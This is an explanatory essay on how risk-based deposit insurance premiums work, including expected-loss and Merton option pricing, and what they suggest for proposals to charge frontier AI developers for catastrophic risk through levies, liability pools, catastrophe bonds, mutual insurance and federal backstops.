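# Risk-based deposit insurance pricing and its lessons for charging AI developers for catastrophic risk

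## Deposit insurance premiums and the case for an AI levy

Deposit insurance repays a failed bank's customers, up to a legal limit. In the United States, it comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that Congress created in 1933 after more than 9,000 banks had failed in four years. Banks pay for the insurance through premiums, and since 1993 the FDIC has had to base each bank's premium on the risk the bank poses. Some writers on AI policy want a similar charge, an AI risk levy, for AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The levy would be compulsory, and its size would depend on how much catastrophic risk regulators thought the developer was creating. Banks have paid risk-based premiums for more than thirty years, long enough to show where such schemes tend to go wrong.

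### How banks pay for the guarantee

When an insured bank fails, the FDIC pays the insured depositors quickly and later recovers what it can by selling the bank's assets. If a bank owes $500 million, all in insured deposits, and its assets sell for $440 million, the FDIC loses the $60 million difference. The Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay into, covers that loss. Taxpayers back the fund indirectly. Ellis (2013) explains in *Deposit Insurance Funding* that the FDIC may borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury to cover insurance losses, and that the law requires the banks to repay it.

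The FDIC calls a bank's premium its assessment and calculates it by multiplying a rate by an assessment base. Until 2011 the base was the bank's domestic deposits, and since then it has been roughly the bank's total liabilities. The FDIC expresses rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so one basis point is one cent a year for every $100 of the base. A bank with an assessment base of $1 billion owes $500,000 a year at a rate of 5 basis points and $2 million at 20 basis points.

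The FDIC judges whether the fund is big enough by its reserve ratio, which is the fund's balance divided by the estimated total of insured deposits. In the middle of 1995, the fund for commercial banks held $24.7 billion, or 1.29% of the deposits it insured. The fund can be this small relative to deposits because it only has to cover the banks that fail. The ratio drops when failures drain the fund, and also when insured deposits grow faster than the money coming in. Congress has set a minimum ratio since 1989, which was 1.25% at first and has been 1.35% since 2010. In 2011, the FDIC adopted a long-term goal of 2%.

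A bank's rate depends on how much money the fund needs from the industry as a whole and on how the FDIC divides that total between safe and risky banks. The two are easy to confuse because a bank sees only one bill, but rates can rise steeply for every bank even if risky banks pay the same rate as safe ones.

### What was wrong with a flat rate

For nearly sixty years, the law required the FDIC to charge banks a uniform rate regardless of risk, initially about 8.3 basis points of domestic deposits. According to *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry et al., 2020), banks paid that rate until 1950, when the fund passed $1 billion and the industry objected to the size of both the fund and the premiums. The FDIC then began rebating part of the premiums. Few banks failed in those decades, so how premiums were divided among banks seemed to matter little.

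A flat rate creates a cross-subsidy from safer banks to riskier ones. Suppose two banks each hold $1 billion of deposits. One lends cautiously, and the FDIC expects to lose an average of $300,000 a year on it. The other lends heavily against half-built office towers, and its expected loss is $1.36 million a year. A fair premium would charge each bank the loss the insurer expects from it. At a flat rate of 8.3 basis points, both pay $830,000. The FDIC breaks even, but the cautious bank pays $530,000 more than its fair premium and the risky bank pays $530,000 less.

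Besides being unfair, a flat premium encourages banks to take more risk. Suppose the cautious bank starts lending against office towers too. Its expected cost to the fund rises by more than $1 million a year, but its premium stays the same. Shareholders keep the extra interest if the loans do well, while the fund, and through it every other bank, bears a good part of the loss if the loans cause the bank to fail. Taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard. Uninsured depositors would respond by demanding higher interest or moving their money. Insured depositors have little reason to pay attention, and the guarantee is meant to have this effect because anxious depositors cause bank runs. But it also removes the higher interest that depositors would otherwise charge a riskier bank, and a flat premium does not replace that with another charge for risk.

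From 1980 through 1994, more than 2,900 banks and thrifts (lenders that specialize in mortgages) failed, at a total cost that Ellis puts at almost $200 billion. The separate fund that insured thrifts went bankrupt, and taxpayers paid roughly $125 billion. The commercial banks' fund did better, but *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of itself, reports that it was insolvent by $7 billion in 1991, with more than 1,000 banks on the list of those in trouble. Flat pricing does not explain all of this, since Ellis attributes the failures to a series of recessions, but after the losses people were no longer indifferent about who paid.

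A 1989 law told the FDIC to study risk-based premiums. The agency's study, published in December 1990, recommended them because they would reduce the cross-subsidy and give banks a financial reason to take less risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 then made them compulsory. The FDIC had to consider a bank's assets and liabilities, how concentrated they were, and how much the fund was likely to lose. It could also consider how much revenue the fund needed. The new system began in January 1993, a year before the deadline, with rates that differed only modestly between banks. To supplement the premiums, the act also let the FDIC close a failing bank, which previously only the bank's chartering authority could do, and told regulators to impose harsher restrictions as a bank's capital fell.

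### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

No one guarantees the debts of AI developers, so the argument for charging them starts with liability law instead. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. A company that could not pay the full damages for which it is liable is judgment-proof, and even a very rich company can be judgment-proof against a large enough disaster.

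In an invented example, a developer is worth $1 trillion and its model might cause a catastrophe costing other people $10 trillion. A safety measure would cut the yearly chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction is worth $10 billion a year to the public (0.1% of $10 trillion), but only $1 billion a year to the developer's owners, who can lose no more than the whole company. If the measure costs $3 billion a year, owners who care only about money will refuse it, even though it would leave society $7 billion a year better off. The gap between what the measure is worth to the public and to the owners widens as the possible harm grows, and nobody could sue the developer after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

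The invented company is close in size to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026, citing Axios). Victims of a disaster could collect far less than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand before the sale at $131 billion. Under the terms Anthropic (2026) announced, the sale would bring in about $79 billion more before fees. But Mowshowitz also estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Most of the remaining value is investors' expectation of future profit, which would probably not survive a catastrophe that was the company's fault.

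Insurance might fill the gap, but insurers may not be able to sell enough of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus filed on October 26, warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The policies that Anthropic already holds "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

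The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is limited evidence, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later shareholder lawsuits, and the warning comes with no estimate of how likely or how large the loss would be. But there are other signs that cover is short. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, points out that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a sum nowhere near catastrophic. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites press reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, though those exclusions affect every business that uses AI, not only the few that develop it. The shortage may also ease. Semafor compares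 it to the trouble insurers had with cyberattacks in the 2010s, when they lost heavily at first and then largely adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and improving their models of the risk.

Private insurance can reduce risk as well as pay claims. LawAI, a research group on AI and the law, gives the example of fire. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, but owners do too little of it because they gain nothing from their neighbors' safety. A company that insures the whole street gains from every fire-resistant house, so it has a reason to press owners to make the changes. An AI risk levy would have the state apply similar pressure to developers where no insurer can.

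A fair objection is that the people who run AI companies care about more than money. They would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, and Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. The judgment-proof argument identifies a missing financial motive, which does not prove that any particular developer is careless. But rivalry makes the missing motive matter more, because a careful developer may lose business to its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a further warning in the prospectus that Anthropic could lose customers and its competitive position if it holds back a model for more safety testing.

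### Where banks and developers differ

A bank's premium pays for a guarantee that reassures depositors who might otherwise run, and the FDIC never owes more than the insured deposits. An AI levy would give the developer no such service. It would substitute for liability that no court could collect, the people at risk would mostly have no relationship with the company, and the harm has no obvious upper limit. The source of moral hazard also differs. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks, and risk-based premiums are an attempt to correct this. An AI developer passes risk to the public even without insurance, because it cannot pay for harm that exceeds its own wealth.

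Deposit insurance also has far more payers than an AI levy would. Between 1934 and 1988 the United States had between 13,000 and 14,500 insured commercial banks, and after a decade of mergers and failures it still had 9,143 at the end of 1997. With thousands of banks paying in, the fund can absorb the failure of an ordinary one, and the FDIC can compare each bank with many others. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If one of them caused a catastrophe, payments from the rest would cover very little of the cost.

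Banks fail often enough for an insurer to learn from past failures. There were 127 in 1992 and 41 in 1993. Only one bank failed in 1997, but by then the FDIC had many hundreds of past cases in which it knew the bank's condition beforehand and the cost of the failure. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so anyone who sets a levy will have to estimate the probability of one without any past cases.

### The five premises

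Supporters of a levy can accept all of these differences and still use the reasoning behind the 1991 act, which is that firms will take less risk if they have to pay for the risk they would otherwise pass to others. Five things need to be true for that to work on AI developers.

1. *A regulator can price the risk.* It has to turn the chance and the size of a catastrophe into a sum of money that is at least roughly right.

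2. *A regulator can rank developers by risk.* This asks for less than a price does in one respect, since an examiner may be able to see that one bank is shakier than another without knowing either one's chance of failure. But the signs have to be visible before anything goes wrong, and a developer must not be able to fake them cheaply.

3. *The ranking is allowed to set the rate.* Knowing which developer is riskier achieves nothing if the law, or political pressure, or fear of harming a weak company leads the regulator to charge them all much the same.

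4. *The difference in rate changes decisions.* A developer weighing whether to release a model early will compare the extra charge with what it stands to gain from the release. If the charge is small beside the gain, the levy raises revenue and leaves the risk where it was.

5. *Developers pay while they are taking the risk.* A bill that arrives after the disaster may reach a company that can no longer pay it, or the wrong company altogether. Ellis makes this point about insurance schemes that collect only once a bank has failed: the survivors pay for the losses of the banks that are gone, and moral hazard gets worse.

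## Proposals to charge AI developers for catastrophic risk

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one company's model causes a catastrophe and the damages exceed what that company can pay, every other leading developer must help cover the rest. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which the surviving insurers in a US state pay the claims of one that has failed.

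He points to the formulas the FDIC uses for banks as a way to divide the bill. Each developer would owe a share proportional to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as the computing power it uses, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in its models, and its revenue from AI products.

Suppose a developer causes $600 billion of damage and can pay $200 billion. Its rivals owe the other $400 billion. If the formula gives three rivals scores of 50, 30 and 20, they pay $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion. Nobody pays until courts have decided who was liable, and the money goes to the victims.

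Friedman hopes the prospect of having to pay such a bill would change developers' behavior long before one arrived. Developers would have a reason to watch each other, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and give away tools that make models easier to control. A company now gains little from giving away a safety tool, but under shared liability it would gain whenever a rival became less likely to cause a disaster.

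Friedman writes that a safer company would owe less under the formula, but all three inputs he lists measure size. A developer could halve the chance of its model causing a disaster without changing any of them.

### When the rivals start paying

Moral hazard is an obvious worry, since rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's cleanest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals owe nothing until the responsible company has spent everything it has, much as an insurer pays nothing until the policyholder has met the deductible. In the example above, the company would lose its whole $200 billion before anyone else paid.

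He doubts that this threshold suits AI, however, because keeping a bankrupt company alive could be safer for everyone. The company might have been close to a major safety breakthrough, or better placed than anyone else to prevent further harm. Its staff and technology might otherwise end up with a less scrupulous owner, possibly a foreign competitor.

Friedman therefore lists other possible triggers. Rivals could start paying above a fixed sum, above some percentage of the company's means, or when a designated authority decided. They could also still pay only after the company had exhausted its means, with exceptions. These alternatives bring back some moral hazard. If the rivals started paying at $50 billion, the company in the example would keep $150 billion that it would otherwise have lost. Friedman would offset this by treating the rivals' money as a loan that the company must repay,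 and by restricting its access to government grants and legal safe harbors.

He also replies that moral hazard exists already. The public now bears any damage that a developer cannot pay for, and shared liability would move that cost to other AI companies, which can do more to reduce the risk. This seems right, but with an exhaustion threshold, the owners of a reckless developer would lose exactly as much as they would under ordinary liability law. All the new pressure would have to come from competitors, who would need to be able to inspect the company's safety work and have some way to make it change.

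The competitors might also be unable to pay, because a disaster bad enough to bankrupt one leading developer could easily reduce the value of the others just as their bills came due.

### Selling the risk to investors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers make annual payments to investors who agree to lose their investment if a disaster happens. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds.

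A developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond and hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly return, known as a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster met the conditions written into the bond, some or all of the investors' money would go toward the damages. Otherwise, investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

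Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds want much more than their expected loss, especially when nobody can model the risk well, so Reti and Weil add four to six times that 2%, for a coupon of 10% to 14% a year. Most of the coupon compensates investors for uncertainty.

The coupon would have two parts, a base rate and a surcharge that depends on the developer's safety practices. To set the surcharge, Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, a safety rating similar to a credit rating, with lower surcharges for better scores. An industry consortium or a standards authority would compile the index from audits and from tests by specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which already examine models for dangerous abilities.

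The conditions for a payout are hard to write. A bond that pays when a court awards damages will usually compensate the right people, but slowly. A bond that pays when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to resources above a set limit, is quicker but may pay for the wrong things. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) also expects large AI incidents to create a market for such bonds, but notes that mismatches between trigger and loss remain a significant problem. Reti and Weil's third option is to pay once AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a certain level. This avoids arguments over whose model was at fault, but weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

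A more basic limit is the amount of cover. Reti and Weil assume that five large developers would each spend about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total, which would buy between roughly $350 million and $500 million of cover at a coupon of 10% to 14%. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made a minimum amount of cover a condition of a license. Even that would be far below Friedman's figures of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The surcharge would also be small, since a developer whose terrible safety score doubled its bill would pay an extra $10 million a year.

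Reti and Weil argue that the bonds would be informative even if nobody bought them, because a failed sale would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors could not judge the danger and preferred to buy something else. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are skeptical for a similar reason. Developers know far more about their models than bond investors do, so somebody would still have to pay to assess the risk before the price was very informative. Investors also have to put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover costly. Bonds of this type supply only about 0.5% of insurance cover against cyberattacks.

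### A mutual insurer

Developers could instead insure one another through a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its customers. Rajiv Dattani and two colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems, argue for one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026). They want the mutual to enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Members would have a reason to take the standards seriously because their own money would be at stake.

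In the longer report led by AIUC, Trout and colleagues use nuclear power as their model. American nuclear operators own a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the report describes as critical to the industry's success in policing itself. An AI mutual could fund research that benefits every developer but that no single developer wants to pay for. It could also remain independent enough of each member to act as a check on that member.

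Members would pay into the mutual, which would judge their risk and spend the money on claims and shared research. The report's sketch of the mutual has no formula for what each member would owe. Friedman suggests scaling contributions to risk, and expects that shared liability would lead developers to form mutuals anyway. Companies that met minimum safety standards would get basic cover, and further cover would depend on further precautions.

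An AI mutual would have very few members, though, and Trout and colleagues do not expect outside insurers to supply most of the money, so it could pay out little more than its members had put in or promised. The developers who owned the mutual would also decide how strict it was. They might be tough on a reckless rival whose mistakes could cost them money, but they might also agree on standards too weak to inconvenience any of them.

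### Layers of cover, with the government on top

Several writers look to the Price-Anderson Act as a model for covering losses too large for any private arrangement. Congress passed it in 1957, after private insurers had declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. If a reactor melts down today, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. Reactor operators collectively pay the next $13 billion or so, and the government provides a backstop beyond that. The operators owe their contributions only after an accident.

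Trout and colleagues credit the act with giving insurers enough confidence to enter the market and electric utilities the cover they needed to invest. The scheme has also earned the government a modest profit.

The act has a weaker record as a way of pricing risk. The government used to charge each plant for its protection at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this fee gave operators no reason to take more care over anything except how large a plant to build.

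Proposals for AI divide the coverage differently. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) would require developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme losses. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would also combine clear liability with compulsory insurance, and reserve government schemes for strictly uninsurable risks. Under both proposals, private insurers would assess the risk in the first layer and set the premiums. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers can be trusted to do this because they lose their own money when they price a risk badly.

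Many insurers currently prefer not to cover AI. More than 60 insurance groups filed in 2026 to exclude it from their policies, according to CSIS. One company's wording bars any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a lawsuit. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover.

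CSIS proposes a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Developers would bear the first part of any loss, an industry fund would cover the next part, and the federal government would pay only above that. CSIS describes a private layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, though it attaches little importance to the exact figures.

CSIS also wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but collect evidence before settling its terms, warning that Congress would otherwise be acting "in the dark." The first step would be a federal database of AI incidents, followed by a survey of the losses that insurers refuse to cover.

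Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, including how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. The drug company Merck and its insurers, with about $1.4 billion at stake, spent years in court over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack before settling in January 2024.

Some specialists think the insurance market will adapt to AI on its own. CSIS cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect AI insurance to develop much as cyber insurance did. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government will never have to pay anything under the backstop.

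That is true of the payouts, but a free guarantee can still affect how companies behave. Developers that pay nothing for federal protection are in the same position as banks charged a flat premium, with the rate set at zero. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism insurance program, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that a well-designed backstop can work like a corrective charge, one equal to the expected harm an activity imposes on others, while a badly designed backstop creates severe moral hazard.

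CSIS would use industry money to pay claims before federal money, so that developers keep a financial stake in avoiding losses. Trout and colleagues add that the government could attach conditions to its promise, such as tighter security, more disclosure or premiums. Neither plan includes a formula that would charge a riskier developer more for the federal layer.

### A fee for each training run

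Trout's own 2024 proposal is an attempt to price the government's protection. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would then indemnify the developer by taking over its liability for the disasters the program covers.

The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods, and on experts' estimates of how likely a disaster was and how bad it would be. If experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

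A government agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, but Trout doubts that officials could keep up with what developers know about their own systems. The program would therefore estimate the probabilities by regularly surveying experts, perhaps once a year. Developers would have to take part before they could train a new model, although most respondents would be independent.

To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay the experts through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of them put a risk at 1 in 1,000, and the group predicted that only 15% would, everyone who gave that answer gets a bonus.

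The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 will expect that answer to be more popular than the group predicts, and so has a financial reason to give it. This holds only if the person expects most of the others to be honest.

Developers have a reason to lie, since low estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests making the reward for honesty much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second rule, developers would all benefit from giving low estimates together, but this collusion would be harder to sustain because each could gain by giving higher estimates that raise its rivals' fees. The rule may also tempt developers to exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models, which is one reason the independent experts need to outnumber the companies. Trout accepts that the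 method needs more testing.

Trout criticizes the old nuclear fees for depending only on power output, but his own fee could have a similar fault. His sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If every question took that form, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size. Trout mentions individualized fees, so the survey could presumably cover each company separately, but he does not explain how.

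Trout would spend the money on safety research rather than build up a fund for victims. The spending would go through a system that gives extra public money to projects with many backers. For each project, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total to set the project's funding. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project receives only that $4 million. The formula directs more public money to research that several companies find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others.

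If the fees were spent this way, the Treasury would have to find the money for any compensation elsewhere. Trout says the fee is mainly meant to make developers more careful, and that even governments could not compensate for the worst disasters.

### What developers already pay

New York has passed a law that charges AI developers, though not for risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), companies must pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the law if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

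The act has no rule for calculating those shares. The state could split the cost equally or in proportion to revenue. The new oversight office can write regulations, but it does not appear to have chosen a method yet. If the office cost $20 million a year and four companies were liable, an equal split would charge each of them $5 million. A split by revenue would charge $10 million to a company that earned half of the group's total revenue. Under either method, a developer that made its models much safer would pay the same as before.

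The charge is still compulsory. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it pays late, the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

The office is only just starting work. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and by mid-November it had opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit the computing power that developers use (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). These rules govern conduct, so a developer could obey them without paying for the remaining risk.

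The same is true of the main provisions that CSIS describes in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that members of Congress released in June 2026. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. CSIS thinks this may include New York's requirements, so the draft could override the state's charge too.

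The table compares how each charge would vary. Size may be a rough guide to risk if larger models are more dangerous, but it does not show which of two developers of the same size poses more risk.

| Design | Varies with risk? | Varies with size? | Due only after a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | Intended, but the suggested inputs measure size | Yes: computing power, parameters and revenue | Yes |
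| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Yes, through the index surcharge | With the amount of cover bought | No, yearly |
| Mutual insurer (Trout, Kvist and Dattani) | Possible, if contributions follow risk | Open | Depends on how members fund it |
| Staged federal backstop (CSIS) | No formula for the industry or federal layers | Open | Yes, for the industry layer if it copies Price-Anderson |
| Government indemnity (Trout) | Yes, through the expert survey | Yes, with effective compute | No, for each training run |
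| RAISE Act charge (New York State Senate) | No | Possibly; the basis for shares is open | No |

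## What a fair price for catastrophic risk would be

A regulator that wants to charge for risk must first decide what the charge should equal. Economists and lawmakers have used at least four standards, which can produce quite different charges for the same bank.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of insured deposits and a 0.5% chance of failing in the coming year, and that its failure would cost the FDIC $200 million. Its fair premium is the FDIC's expected loss, which is 0.5% of $200 million, or $1 million a year. *Options Paper August 2000* (FDIC, 2000) calculates expected loss from the chance that a bank fails, the deposits exposed, and the share of those deposits the fund would lose.

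The market value of the guarantee is what private investors would charge to provide it. They would want extra payment for a promise that tends to cost them money in bad times, so they might ask for $1.6 million.

A corrective charge is based on everybody's losses, not only the insurer's. If a bank has a 0.5% chance of failing, and its failure would cost the insurer $200 million and borrowers, uninsured depositors and local businesses another $100 million, the expected harm to others is 0.5% of $300 million, or $1.5 million. The charge is meant to make the bank's owners take that harm into account, so it works whether or not the victims receive the money.

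A contribution toward a fund target depends on how much money the fund lacks. If a bank's insured deposits grow by $100 million, the fund needs another $1.35 million to keep its reserve ratio at 1.35%, even if the bank is perfectly safe. If the fund is already well above its target, it needs no contribution from even a very risky bank.

Garnett and colleagues note that the 1991 act requires the FDIC to consider each bank's risk and also allows it to consider the fund's need for revenue. The FDIC described its duties to price risk and to keep the fund at a target level as "conflicting mandates." Pricing for risk alone would mean charging each bank its expected loss and accepting whatever total that raised, whereas pricing only to maintain the fund would mean starting with the total needed and dividing it among the banks.

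Pennacchi (2009), in *Deposit Insurance*, sees no reason in finance theory to tie premiums to the fund's balance, because premiums should reflect future failures and the balance depends on past premiums and failures. A target balance is usually defended as a way to protect taxpayers, since banks have to refill the fund after a crisis. Pennacchi doubts that governments will hold banks to this. When the thrifts' insurance fund collapsed in the 1980s, the surviving thrifts argued that they should not pay for the recklessness of the failed ones, and in 1989 Congress agreed that taxpayers would help.

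The AI proposals also involve different kinds of charges. Trout says his fee on training runs can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, or corrective charge. The coupon on Reti and Weil's catastrophe bonds would be a market price. New York's charge under the RAISE Act is closest to a fund contribution, since the state divides the cost of an office among the companies.

### A guarantee as an option

The economist Robert Merton showed in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977) that a deposit guarantee is worth the same as a put option on the bank's assets, which is the right to sell them at a fixed price on a fixed date, whatever they are worth by then. This makes it possible to put a market value on the guarantee without waiting for banks to fail.

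The insurer has in effect promised to buy the bank's assets for the amount the bank owes its depositors. If the bank owes $1 billion and its assets are worth $1.08 billion, the owners have no use for this promise. If the assets fall to $940 million, the insurer takes them over, pays the depositors $1 billion and loses $60 million. A put option on the assets with a strike price of $1 billion would pay its holder the same $60 million. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing such options, which Merton could then apply to banks.

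Maude and Perraudin (1995), in *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom*, give a version of the formula. For a bank that pays no dividends it is:

G = D × Φ(y + σ√T) − A × Φ(y)

where y = [ln(D/A) − σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

- G is the value of the guarantee.
- D is the bank's insured deposits.
- A is the current value of the bank's assets.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return.
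- T is the time in years until the insurer next audits the bank.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ (phi) of a number is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below that number.

The first term is the value of what the insurer may have to pay depositors, and the second is the value of the assets it would get in return. No interest rate appears because the deposits are assumed to earn the safe rate, which cancels out.

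If the bank with $1 billion of deposits and $1.08 billion of assets has an asset volatility of 5% and its next audit is in one year, then y is about −1.56, Φ(y) is 0.0589 and Φ(y + σ√T) is 0.0650. The guarantee is worth $65.0 million minus $63.6 million, or about $1.4 million, which is 14 basis points of deposits.

The price is very sensitive to risk. If the volatility doubles to 10%, the guarantee is worth about $13.2 million, more than nine times as much. If the volatility stays at 5% but the bank's cushion of assets over deposits halves to $40 million, the value rises to about $6.3 million.

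The audit matters because the model assumes that the insurer closes any bank it finds insolvent. Maude and Perraudin point out that if audits cost nothing, regulators could watch a bank continuously and close it the moment its capital ran out. The guarantee would then be worth nothing, because all of its value comes from what can go wrong between audits. Real regulators often wait longer because closing a bank can itself do damage, so Maude and Perraudin also tested models in which the authorities let a failing bank stay open.

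Nobody can observe the volatility of a bank's assets directly, so economists usually infer it from the bank's share price. The method can be extended to companies with no record of insured failures. In *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, Acker and Jacewitz applied it to four issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. They estimated that a guarantee would have cost between almost nothing and nearly 13 cents a year per dollar insured, depending on the issuer and the date. The issuers' capital cushions averaged only 0.9% of assets, compared with about 9.5% for banks.

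An AI developer's owners also hold something like a put option. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, limited liability lets the owners give up the company and leave $9 trillion unpaid. But Merton's formula cannot value this option. A bank fails because its assets lose value, and markets give some idea of how much those assets move. A developer would fail because of the damage it did to others, and no market tracks how large that damage could be. Anthropic's share price only shows how unsure investors are about its profits.

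### Failures that come together

A car insurer with a million customers can predict its claims quite well, because one driver's crash rarely causes another's. Banks tend to fail in groups, since a recession hurts most of their borrowers at once. An insurer that charges banks only the losses it expects on average will make small profits in most years and lose them all in a few terrible ones.

Pennacchi argues that a fair market premium has to exceed the expected loss. He compares the premium to the extra interest a bank pays on uninsured debt. If a five-year Treasury note pays 4% and a risky bank has to pay 6% on five-year debt, investors want 2 percentage points for bearing the risk of default, and a guarantee against that default should cost the same. Research on corporate debt finds that these gaps exceed the average losses from default, because investors also want compensation for losing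 money in recessions, when their other investments are doing badly too.

VoxEU writes the result as a formula:

fair market premium = EDF × LGD + SRP

EDF (expected default frequency) is the bank's chance of failing in a year. LGD (loss given default) is the insurer's loss if the bank fails. SRP (systematic risk premium) is the extra payment for losses that occur in bad times.

Leaving out the extra payment costs the insurer money and can also rank banks in the wrong order. Pennacchi compares two banks with the same capital and volatility, one of which holds assets more exposed to recessions. Investors demand a higher return on such assets, in his example 2% a year above the safe rate instead of 1%. That higher average return makes the exposed bank slightly less likely to fail.

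Merton's formula can show the size of this effect for the bank whose guarantee is worth $1.4 million. The bank's expected loss is about $870,000 a year if its assets earn 1% above the safe rate, but only about $520,000 if they earn 2%. The market value of the guarantee is $1.4 million in both cases. An insurer that charged expected losses would therefore charge about 40% less to the bank that was more likely to fail in a crisis.

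Pennacchi (2006), in *Deposit insurance, bank regulation, and financial system risks*, uses a model to show that banks whose premiums cover only expected losses still have a reason to take too much of the kind of risk that makes many banks fail together. Lee, Lin and Tsai (2015), in *The pricing of deposit insurance in the presence of systematic risk*, extend Merton's model to allow for joint failures and find that premiums based on each bank's own chance of failure are too low. An insurer may also recover less from each failed bank when it has many to sell at once. Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer (2010), in the New York Fed's *Economic Policy Review*, analyze how premiums could include the risk of a wider banking collapse.

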